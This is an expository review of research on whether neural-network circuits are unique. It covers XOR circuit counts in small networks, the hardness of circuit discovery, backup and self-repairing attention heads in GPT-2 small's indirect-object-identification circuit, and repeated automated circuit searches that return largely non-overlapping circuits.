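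### The counts for XOR

In the XOR case, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every input. Each could be read as a system of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and a reading. Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms instead of circuits, and with only two candidate algorithms for XOR, they found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network.

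A list of all perfect circuits can include some that contain others, just as the 231 faithful circuits in the nine-head example include the 36 minimal ones. The number of real alternatives may therefore be well below 85. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality.

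All three numbers are lower bounds on the number of possible explanations. XOR can be built from logic gates in infinitely many ways, so testing more than two algorithms could only add to the 159 mappings. The 535.8 readings are all in terms of logic gates, but a network that computes with continuous values doesn't have to compute with gates. A researcher who accepted circuits within some tolerance, as most studies of language models do, would keep the 85 perfect circuits and probably add others.

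### Many places and many algorithms

Interchangeable attention heads give one algorithm several places in which to run. The 535.8 readings per circuit are a different matter, because there the place is fixed and the algorithm varies. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, illustrates this with an XOR network small enough to write out. For inputs of 0 or 1, its three hidden neurons are approximately

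$$h_1 = x_1,\quad h_2 = x_2,\quad h_3 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2,$$

and the output is 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Two students, Alice and Bob, each explain how it works.

| | Intermediate values | Condition for output 1 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$ ("$x_1$ but not $x_2$"), $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$ ("$x_2$ but not $x_1$") | $a_1 + a_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$ | OR |
| Bob | $b_1 = 1 - h_3$ ("not both"), $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ ("at least one") | $b_1 + b_2 > \tfrac{3}{2}$ | AND |

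Substituting the definitions into either student's condition gives the original condition, so both students describe the network's output correctly. But Alice interprets the output neuron as an OR gate, while Bob interprets it as an AND gate.

Interventions don't settle the dispute either. Setting both of Alice's values to 1, a combination that no input produces, gives a sum of 2 and an output of 1, as OR predicts. Setting both of Bob's values to 0, which no input produces either, gives an output of 0, as AND predicts. Méloux and colleagues report the same problem in their trained networks, where several incompatible explanations passed even strict causal tests.

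*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective, which goes further than the example requires. Alice and Bob agree on every weight and on the output for every input, even when values inside the network are altered. They disagree only about which sums of neurons should be named. Deciding how many of the 535.8 readings differ in a way that matters would require a test of when two explanations are equivalent, such as the one Sun and Toneva propose.

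Swapping components can't reveal this kind of non-uniqueness, because Alice and Bob use the same three neurons. Successfully substituting one head for another is evidence of a second location, but it doesn't show how many algorithms fit each location.

### What raises and lowers the count

When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers of their networks, the median number of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Much of this increase may come from irrelevant components, each of which doubles the count. Fourteen of them would turn 38 circuits into about 620,000, and fifteen would turn them into about 1.2 million, without adding any minimal circuits.

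Training one network on several gates at once lowered the number of circuits, presumably because the network used otherwise idle neurons to compute the extra gates. The circuit was still not unique, and longer training and noise did not make it unique either. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies digits, so the effect is not limited to logic gates.

A 2026 workshop study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied these conditions more systematically, again with small multilayer perceptrons and Boolean tasks. It confirmed that larger hidden layers produce many more equivalent circuits. Surprisingly, uniqueness correlated only weakly with methods that push a network to use fewer or less overlapping components: L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and drives many to zero, and orthogonalisation,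 which pushes weight vectors to point in unrelated directions.

Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, but their circuits were increasingly redundant. These findings can both be true if most of the circuits consist of the same pathway plus parts that do nothing, in which case there would be one minimal circuit and a great many faithful ones.

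### Trying to choose between circuits

If many circuits pass one test, a stricter test may leave fewer. A series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tries this with a small XOR network. The series first groups circuits by which neurons they keep, and represents each group by the circuit with the most connections. Several of these representatives scored perfectly on the four possible inputs. The series then mostly compares two of them, numbered 34 and 44.

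The mildest tests check only outputs. Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit begin to disagree with the full network, but neither set 34 nor set 44 was clearly worse. Set 44 seemed to follow the network's logit more closely on the input (0, 0), while set 34 more often gave the same final answer. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0, 10), did not separate them either. In a second network, trained almost without noise, output tests did separate some circuits, but the rankings conflicted, with one circuit doing better under noise and another on unusual inputs.

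The next tests change the value of a neuron. If the neuron belongs to the circuit, the change should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way. Set 34 came slightly closer to this than set 44. If the neuron lies outside the circuit, the change should have little effect on the full network. Both sets passed when the new value was within the neuron's normal range, but every circuit failed with extreme values. According to the series, set 34 did better overall, but the gap is too small to decide between the two sets.

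*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, divides the network into a circuit and its surroundings, then uses activation patching to combine a clean run with a corrupted one. Several circuits scored perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity but differed in completeness and independence. The post calls a circuit complete if clean surroundings can't restore the behaviour without it, and independent if corrupted surroundings don't disturb it. Only Set 34 had the highest score on both completeness and independence.

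| Test | Result | Removed from the final two |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, with noisy and unusual inputs | No clear difference | 0 |
| Interventions on single neurons | Set 34 slightly ahead | 0 |
| Counterfactual combinations of two runs | Set 34 ahead on two of four scores | 1 |

The search ended with several circuits, because the neurons in set 34 can be connected in more than one way that gives perfect accuracy. These variants all scored the same on the counterfactual tests, even though some are not contained in one another. The neurons were selected using these tests, but the tests did not rule out any of the leading ways to connect them.

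Completeness is also an odd way to choose between circuits if the network has redundant components. In Wang and colleagues' example of two identical chains, clean values in either chain restore the behaviour, so both chains would fail the completeness test equally badly. The test can favour one circuit over another only if they differ in how much of the behaviour the rest of the network can produce without them. It favours circuits that include the redundant components, which is reasonable but the opposite of looking for the smallest circuit.

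### Why exhaustive counting stops at small networks

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, which form 262,144 subsets. With five neurons in each hidden layer, it has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a faster algorithm could avoid testing them all. It proves that no algorithm can efficiently answer most of the questions researchers would like to ask on every network, unless widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP are false.

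Here, a circuit is a set of neurons $C$ in a multilayer perceptron $M$. A circuit is sufficient for an input $x$ if it produces the same output as the full network, $C(x) = M(x)$, when it runs without the other neurons. The search problem is to find a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons or show that none exists, and the counting problem is to count such circuits. Each problem has a local version, for a given input, and a global version, in which the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

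| Problem | Given input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Count minimal sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a small set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit (a blocking set) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
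| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a fast method of finding one would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The global search problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^p$ and is thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every possible input. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems, and a fast method for the hardest of them would also make every NP problem easy.

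Adolfi and colleagues' main proof turns the clique problem, which is NP-complete, into a search for circuits. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all directly connected to one another, and the problem is to find one of a given size $k$. Given any graph, they build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each connection and one output neuron. A connection's neuron is active only if the circuit includes the neurons for both of its end points. The output neuron needs at least $k(k-1)/2$ active connection neurons, which is the number of connections in a clique of $k$ points. A circuit with $k + k(k-1)/2 + 2$ neurons is therefore sufficient only if its points form a clique.

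For example, take five points that are all connected to one another, and let $k = 3$. The network has 17 neurons, and a sufficient circuit needs eight of them: three points, their three connections, the input and the output. Any three of the five points form a clique, so there are ten such circuits. Because each clique corresponds to exactly one circuit, counting the circuits is as hard as counting the cliques.

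The network in this proof has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient algorithm that would be guaranteed to come close to the smallest circuit, or to find it with high probability.

A quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, can still be found in a few tests. If the neurons were removed one by one, in any order, the full network would work and the empty one wouldn't, so at some step a working circuit must be followed by one that fails. Testing the midpoint of the sequence and then repeatedly halving the remaining range finds such a step in about ten tests for a network of 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may contain any number of neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, is well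 suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to solve the harder problems in general.

A researcher can also check whether a behaviour survives every removal of up to $k$ neurons from a chosen set, as long as the set is small. A set of 12 has at most 4,096 subsets to remove, however large the rest of the network is. This suits the study of interchangeable parts, where a researcher usually has only a few candidates to test. The number of input neurons must also be small to guarantee the result for all possible inputs.

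The NP-complete problems can also be translated into logical satisfiability problems. Software for solving these often works well in practice, although it can't be fast in every case.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. A search is more likely to find a working circuit in a network with many redundant components, for instance. But such a network also has more circuits that could explain the same behavior, so a researcher may learn less from finding one.

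### From neurons to attention heads

Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit, so their count of perfect circuits is complete and depends only on the network and the chosen test. This is a great advantage over an automated search of a language model, which might return two different circuits because of how the search works.

The implications for transformers are much less clear. These networks have no attention heads to move information between words, and their circuits are made of single neurons. A neuron outputs one number, while a head outputs a vector that later components can use in different ways, so a head may be harder to replace. But GPT-2 small has many more components than any of these networks, which leaves more room for substitutes.

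The XOR task is also a very easy test for a circuit to pass. Two binary inputs allow only four cases and 16 possible functions, so a circuit can easily get all four cases right by luck. Matching the model on each of a thousand IOI prompts would be far harder. Experiments on small networks show that the standard criteria don't guarantee a unique circuit, but they can't show how often the problem arises in larger models. That evidence has to come from language models themselves, where Chen and colleagues also report circuits with little overlap.

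### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept a circuit that helps them predict or control a model, even if other circuits would do equally well. But they acknowledge that this is not enough if the purpose of interpretability is understanding. In that case, they suggest using stronger criteria, based on how well the causes and effects inside the network match those in the algorithm, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist.

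The pragmatic reply is more convincing for prediction than for control. Any faithful circuit can be used to predict a behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires disabling all of them. In the nine-head example, deleting one of the three heads that can do job 1 leaves 24 of the 36 minimal circuits intact, so the behaviour continues. Guaranteeing its removal requires a blocking set, and Adolfi and colleagues' results imply that small blocking sets are hard to find in general. A researcher who doesn't care which circuit is the "true" one may therefore still need to know a good deal about the alternatives.

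*Paper Spotlight* makes a different pragmatic argument: one account among many can still reveal that a network has learned something wrong, such as a shortcut in a model that selects job applicants. This holds when a faithful circuit relies on a shortcut, because the network then contains that shortcut, whatever other circuits it also contains. But another circuit may rely on a shortcut even if the first does not, so finding one circuit without a shortcut is poor evidence that a model is safe.

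*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even those who believe a network implements one particular algorithm need evidence that singles it out. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. That would eliminate many of the circuits counted here, but it can still leave more than one. In one of the paper's examples, a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. Two attention heads that do the same job equally well could present the same difficulty, leaving a researcher to choose between them arbitrarily.

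## What happens when heads are removed from a working model

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can remove heads and see whether the model still works. The best-studied case is the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that seemed to produce the answer, other heads produced it instead, and the model did the task almost as well as before.

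### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, looking first for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that change those heads' inputs, and so on back to the names in the prompt. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along one chosen path. If the logit difference drops, the path carried information needed for the task.

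The final circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table shows what they do on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
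| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
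| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Run alone, the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, or about 3.10 out of 3.56.

The evidence is most direct for the name movers, which on average put 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

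### The backup name movers

To check that they hadn't missed any copies of the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the model without these heads and found other heads that now raised the right name's logit directly. They kept the eight that did not belong to another group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

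Before the removal, four of these eight heads attended to names and copied them, much as the name movers do. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and head 9.7 attended to its second mention. The backups accounted for only part of the recovery. The negative name movers also suppressed the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to promote it.

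### The completeness test

Faithfulness alone gives no reason to include backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away.

The completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, can tell the two circuits apart. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ the set of removed heads, the test measures the gap

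$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

for many choices of $K$.

Suppose $K$ contains the three name movers. The full model keeps most of its performance because it still has the backup heads, but the 13-head circuit has no head left to output the name. Adding the backups to the circuit closes this large performance gap. The test therefore favors circuits that include every spare head, so a complete circuit is closer to the union of all the circuits in a class than to any one of them.

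A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gaps between the circuit and the full model were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. They then built sets one head at a time to maximize the gap, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The model probably has more spare heads that the circuit lacks, but the sets mixed groups in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

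### The minimality test

Spare heads would fail a strict minimality test, because removing one of them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues' looser test allows a head $v$ to stay if its removal matters after some set $K$ of other heads has gone. They look for a $K$ that makes

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

large. For a backup head, $K$ includes the name movers. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

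Wang and colleagues' appendix lists the scores behind this result. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 there, but the main text implies 3.10, so the scores are best compared only with one another. Removing head 9.9 lowers the score to 2.26, and then removing head 10.0 lowers it to 1.91. Removing head 9.6 as well raises it to 2.11, so at that point the circuit does better without 9.6. Head 9.6 still passes the test because the formula uses only the size of the change.

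Removing six of the backups one by one then lowers the score from 2.11 to 0.81. Each removal lowers it by between 0.12 and 0.42, so several backups contribute and none replaces the name movers alone. The largest drop comes from removing 11.2, which had pushed the output toward the wrong name before the name movers were removed.

The appendix also contains something close to a substitution test. For four groups of heads, it gives the circuit's scores with the whole group removed and with all but one of the group's heads removed.

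| Group | No heads left | One head left |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |
| Duplicate token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 8.10: 1.01; 7.9: 0.92; 8.6: 0.86; 7.3: 0.43 |

Heads in the same group are not equal. If a researcher accepted a 20% drop from the intact circuit's score of 2.62, head 4.11 could do the previous token job alone and 5.5 could do the induction job alone, but 2.2 could not replace 4.11 and 6.9 could not replace 5.5. Among the S-inhibition heads, exchanging 8.10 for 7.9 lowers the score by only 0.09, but neither head alone brings the circuit to even 40% of its normal score.

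The groups also differ in how much their heads overlap. The four S-inhibition heads individually add 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.19 to the score, a total of 2.26. Together they add 2.38, so their contributions are roughly additive, with little sign that any head is redundant. The three duplicate token heads add a total of 2.81 separately but only 2.02 together, so part of what each one does is redundant. The appendix doesn't give scores for pairs of heads in these groups, which would show how many heads are needed for each job.

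### Two causes, neither of them necessary

Removing a head to see whether the output changes applies the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 proposal that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why this test fails when two causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and the same is true of Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it.

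The equivalent in a network is a component whose response levels off, so either of two heads alone is enough to bring that response close to its maximum.

In a second version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air. This is preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads this way. Under preemption, a researcher can find the active head, remove it, and see what takes its place. Under overdetermination, removing either head alone has no visible effect, so the researcher has no obvious place to start. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 experiments, and testing every triple would take 487,344.

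*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) confirms that backup heads are easier to find when the search starts from a model without its name movers. It removes the three name movers, measures how the importance of each remaining head changes, and ranks the heads by that change to find the eight known backups. This ranking scored 0.941, where 1 would place every backup above every other head and 0.5 is chance. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model scored only 0.603. However, the method requires knowing which heads to remove first, so it suits preemption better than overdetermination.

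Mueller doubted that overdetermination was common. As of 2024, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, and he thought parallel causes usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The S-inhibition scores fit this view. But he also argued against accepting that a search will miss some redundant components. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic.

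### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), tried to find both kinds of cause by classifying the connections in a circuit. They treat the edges into a component as inputs to a gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums them. In GPT-2 small, they measured how strongly the receiving component affected the output, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

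| Gate | Both inputs | One input | No inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, and noising finds both inputs of an AND gate. Either method finds the inputs of an ADDER gate.

Under noising, search methods differ in how many of an OR gate's inputs they find. ACDC keeps only the input it tests last. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact, finds neither. The same happens with AND gates under denoising.

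Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore run both tests on every edge, add the two effects and keep the edge if the total is large enough. This keeps each input of an OR gate because of its effect under denoising. Running both tests at most about doubles the search time.

They also classify edges by which test finds them. Edges found only by noising are AND, those found only by denoising are OR, and those found by both are ADDER. This should work for EAP, but with ACDC, noising finds one input of an OR gate and denoising finds both, so the input found by both tests would be misclassified as an ADDER.

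To measure completeness, they delete the circuit from the model and see how much of the behaviour survives. They don't use Wang and colleagues' test because its results depend heavily on which sets a researcher samples. With five sampled sets, circuits found by ACDC had an average gap of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.6. In the deletion test, the model still got 29% of IOI prompts right after losing a 5,000-edge circuit that EAP had found by noising. When EAP used both directions, the figure was 9%. The improvement for ACDC was smaller, from 26% to 21%.

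A circuit that passes the deletion test is in effect a blocking set, meaning that removing it destroys the behaviour. The smallest such set includes every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate, whereas the smallest faithful circuit needs only one input of each OR gate and every input of each AND gate. Both include the ADDER inputs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared the gates with the IOI head groups and found that the inputs of an OR gate came almost entirely from a single group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The inputs of AND gates usually came from different groups. This is what we would expect if each group were a role group with spares. The three name movers, however, feed the output through an ADDER gate, so all three contribute to it in the undamaged model.

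### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this behaviour, although it could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

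The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole layer at a time, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the top answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. If later layers depended on the missing one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller.

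In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. When heads were removed from the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their response was most predictable after removals at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

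However, much of this recovery came from later MLP blocks rather than other heads. Some of these blocks normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that supported the answer was removed. At layer 23 this accounted for almost the entire response. The experiments also removed all the heads in a layer at once, so they can't show whether any single head can replace another.

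### Self-repair after removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They ran the models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller ones. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

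Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often work despite self-repair, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance would not hide them. A head near the threshold for inclusion could still be wrongly included or left out.

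Some of the repair does not involve any other component doing more. Before a model calculates its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

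where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, but no other head has changed. On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda regard this as a rough figure.

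They also traced part of the repair to neurons that normally oppose the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

### Heads that push against the answer

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes head 10.7 as a check on copying. If the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less, which looks like repair.

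Heads that suppress a word's logit can also back each other up. When 10.7 has already lowered the logit, 11.10 lowers it less, so removing 10.7 increases 11.10's effect. Wang and colleagues' minimality scores show the same pattern. Removing 10.7 from the circuit raises the score by 0.65, and removing 11.10 raises it by 0.51. Removing both raises it by 1.45, more than the 1.16 expected if they acted independently.

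*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition of this kind, already present in the undamaged model. It proposes a law for how such heads respond to an ablation. On the IOI task, all seven heads that the method could reach and that followed the law were counterweights, which oppose the heads whose removal they seem to compensate for.

Whole layers can also partly cancel each other's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model partly reversed what the previous layer had written. The reversal grew with the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer would also weaken the correction. GPT-2 showed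 no such pattern, so this correction can't explain its backup name movers.

### Active all along, or only after damage

When removing head A does less harm than expected, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Source of the recovery | Its role in the undamaged model | Does it do A's job? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant head | Already supplies the same information as A | Yes |
| Backup head | Does little on these prompts | Only after the damage |
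| Counterweight | Opposes A's contribution | No, it only opposes less |
| Normalisation | Rescales the residual stream | No |

Only a redundant head is interchangeable with A while the model is running normally. A backup head can replace A in a circuit, but the resulting circuit describes how the model could work rather than how it normally does.

The substitution test can't distinguish heads that the undamaged model uses from backups that become active when other heads are removed, because running a circuit means ablating everything outside it. If a researcher replaces the name movers in the IOI circuit with the backups, the test ablates the name movers, which activates the backups. The resulting circuit may be faithful even though the undamaged model hardly uses those heads for the task. Some members of a circuit class may therefore describe the model only in a damaged state.

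Denoising can distinguish a redundant head from a backup head if the researcher uses a value saved from an undamaged run. A redundant head was already supplying the answer in that run, so its saved output should restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. A backup head was mostly inactive, so its saved output should restore little. It would become active only if the model recalculated the head's output with A missing.

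Rushing and Nanda found cases in ordinary text where the backup name movers move names in the intact model. The backups also began to move names on IOI prompts when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually move the name and remove the signal before the backups can act. If so, "backup" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, and they may be ordinary name movers on other inputs.

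### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the published circuit on prompts that its supposed algorithm shouldn't be able to solve. One version adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so discarding every repeated name leaves no answer. Another version mentions Mary three times. They used 200 prompts of each type.

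| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model because of the ablation. The circuit keeps only one path from the names to the duplicate token heads, and that path starts at the second "John". Ablating the rest of the model removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit always suppresses "John", which happens to be right. In the full model, some heads respond to both repetitions. S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, divides its attention about equally between the two names.

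Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They started with the original circuit, kept all 26 of its heads, and added 10 edges for the prompts with "Mary" twice and 20 for those with "Mary" three times. The resulting circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. Some overlap with the original circuit was inevitable because they started from it, but path patching on the new prompts also identified the same heads.

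Previous token heads 4.11 and 2.2 have the same job on the original prompts, where only one name is repeated, but they behave differently on the prompts with two repeated names. There, 4.11 treats both names about equally, while 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues think that 2.2 helps determine which name the model suppresses. Exchanging the two heads on these prompts could change the answer.

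## What repeated automated searches find in language models

Removing heads shows that GPT-2 small has substitutes for some of its parts, but not how many different circuits those parts could form. Running automated searches many times can help answer this. If a behaviour had only one faithful circuit, a reliable search would return it every time. But repeated searches often return circuits with few edges in common. Either the model has several mechanisms for the behaviour, or it has one and the searches don't find it reliably.

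### Where arbitrary choices enter

ACDC deletes edges one at a time, so if two heads in a layer can do the same job, it keeps whichever it tests last. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead runs the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt and estimates the effects of all the edges at once, scoring each edge $e$ as

$$s_e = \left(a_e^{\text{corrupted}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e},$$

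where $a_e$ is the value the edge carries and $M$ is a measure such as the logit difference. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest ones. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, because a single gradient can be close to zero even for an edge that matters.

Two other methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, train a mask, which is a set of adjustable numbers, one for each edge. They tune all the numbers together until the edges that remain can do the task. DiscoGP sets the removed edges to zero, and some papers call a circuit that works under this condition a sheaf.

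| Method | How it picks a circuit | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Deletes edges that barely change the output | Order of the heads within a layer |
| EAP, EAP-IG | Keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects | Details of the prompts, such as the names |
| Edge Pruning, DiscoGP | Trains a mask over all edges | Random starting values and random noise in training |

Standard methods return one circuit per run, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging scores over a dataset treats every prompt as an example of the same computation, and that the usual procedure never checks whether this is true.

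### A search that avoids its earlier results

Chen and colleagues changed DiscoGP so that it looks for alternatives. The search converts each edge's adjustable number into a value $p_e$ between 0 and 1, which is higher the more strongly the search favours keeping edge $e$. If $R$ is the set of edges in a circuit the search has already found and $E$ is the set of all edges, the penalty for using them again is

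$$O = \frac{\sum_{e\in R} p_e}{|E|}.$$

The search minimises the total

$$F + \lambda_s S + \lambda_c C + \lambda_o O.$$

The fidelity term $F$ rewards a circuit that does the task, and the completeness term $C$ rewards a circuit whose removal stops the model from doing it. The sparsity term $S$ has the same form as the overlap penalty but covers every edge, so the penalty for keeping an edge is proportional to $\lambda_s$ if the edge is new and to $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$ if it has been used before. The search can still reuse an edge if the gain in fidelity or completeness outweighs the larger penalty.

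For IOI in GPT-2 small, this method found a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. Both gave the correct name on every test prompt, but the test set contained only prompts that the full model answers correctly. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges in either, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, seven about grammar and one about Python documentation, the overlap between two circuits was 5% to 11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

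Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance. If someone drew circuits of these sizes at random from the 32,491 edges, the expected number of shared edges would be

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46.$$

The real circuits share about twice as many edges as random draws would, nearly eight standard deviations above the expected number, even though the search was designed to avoid shared edges. However, random draws underestimate the overlap to expect, because any working circuit needs paths from the input to the output, which makes some edges more likely than others.

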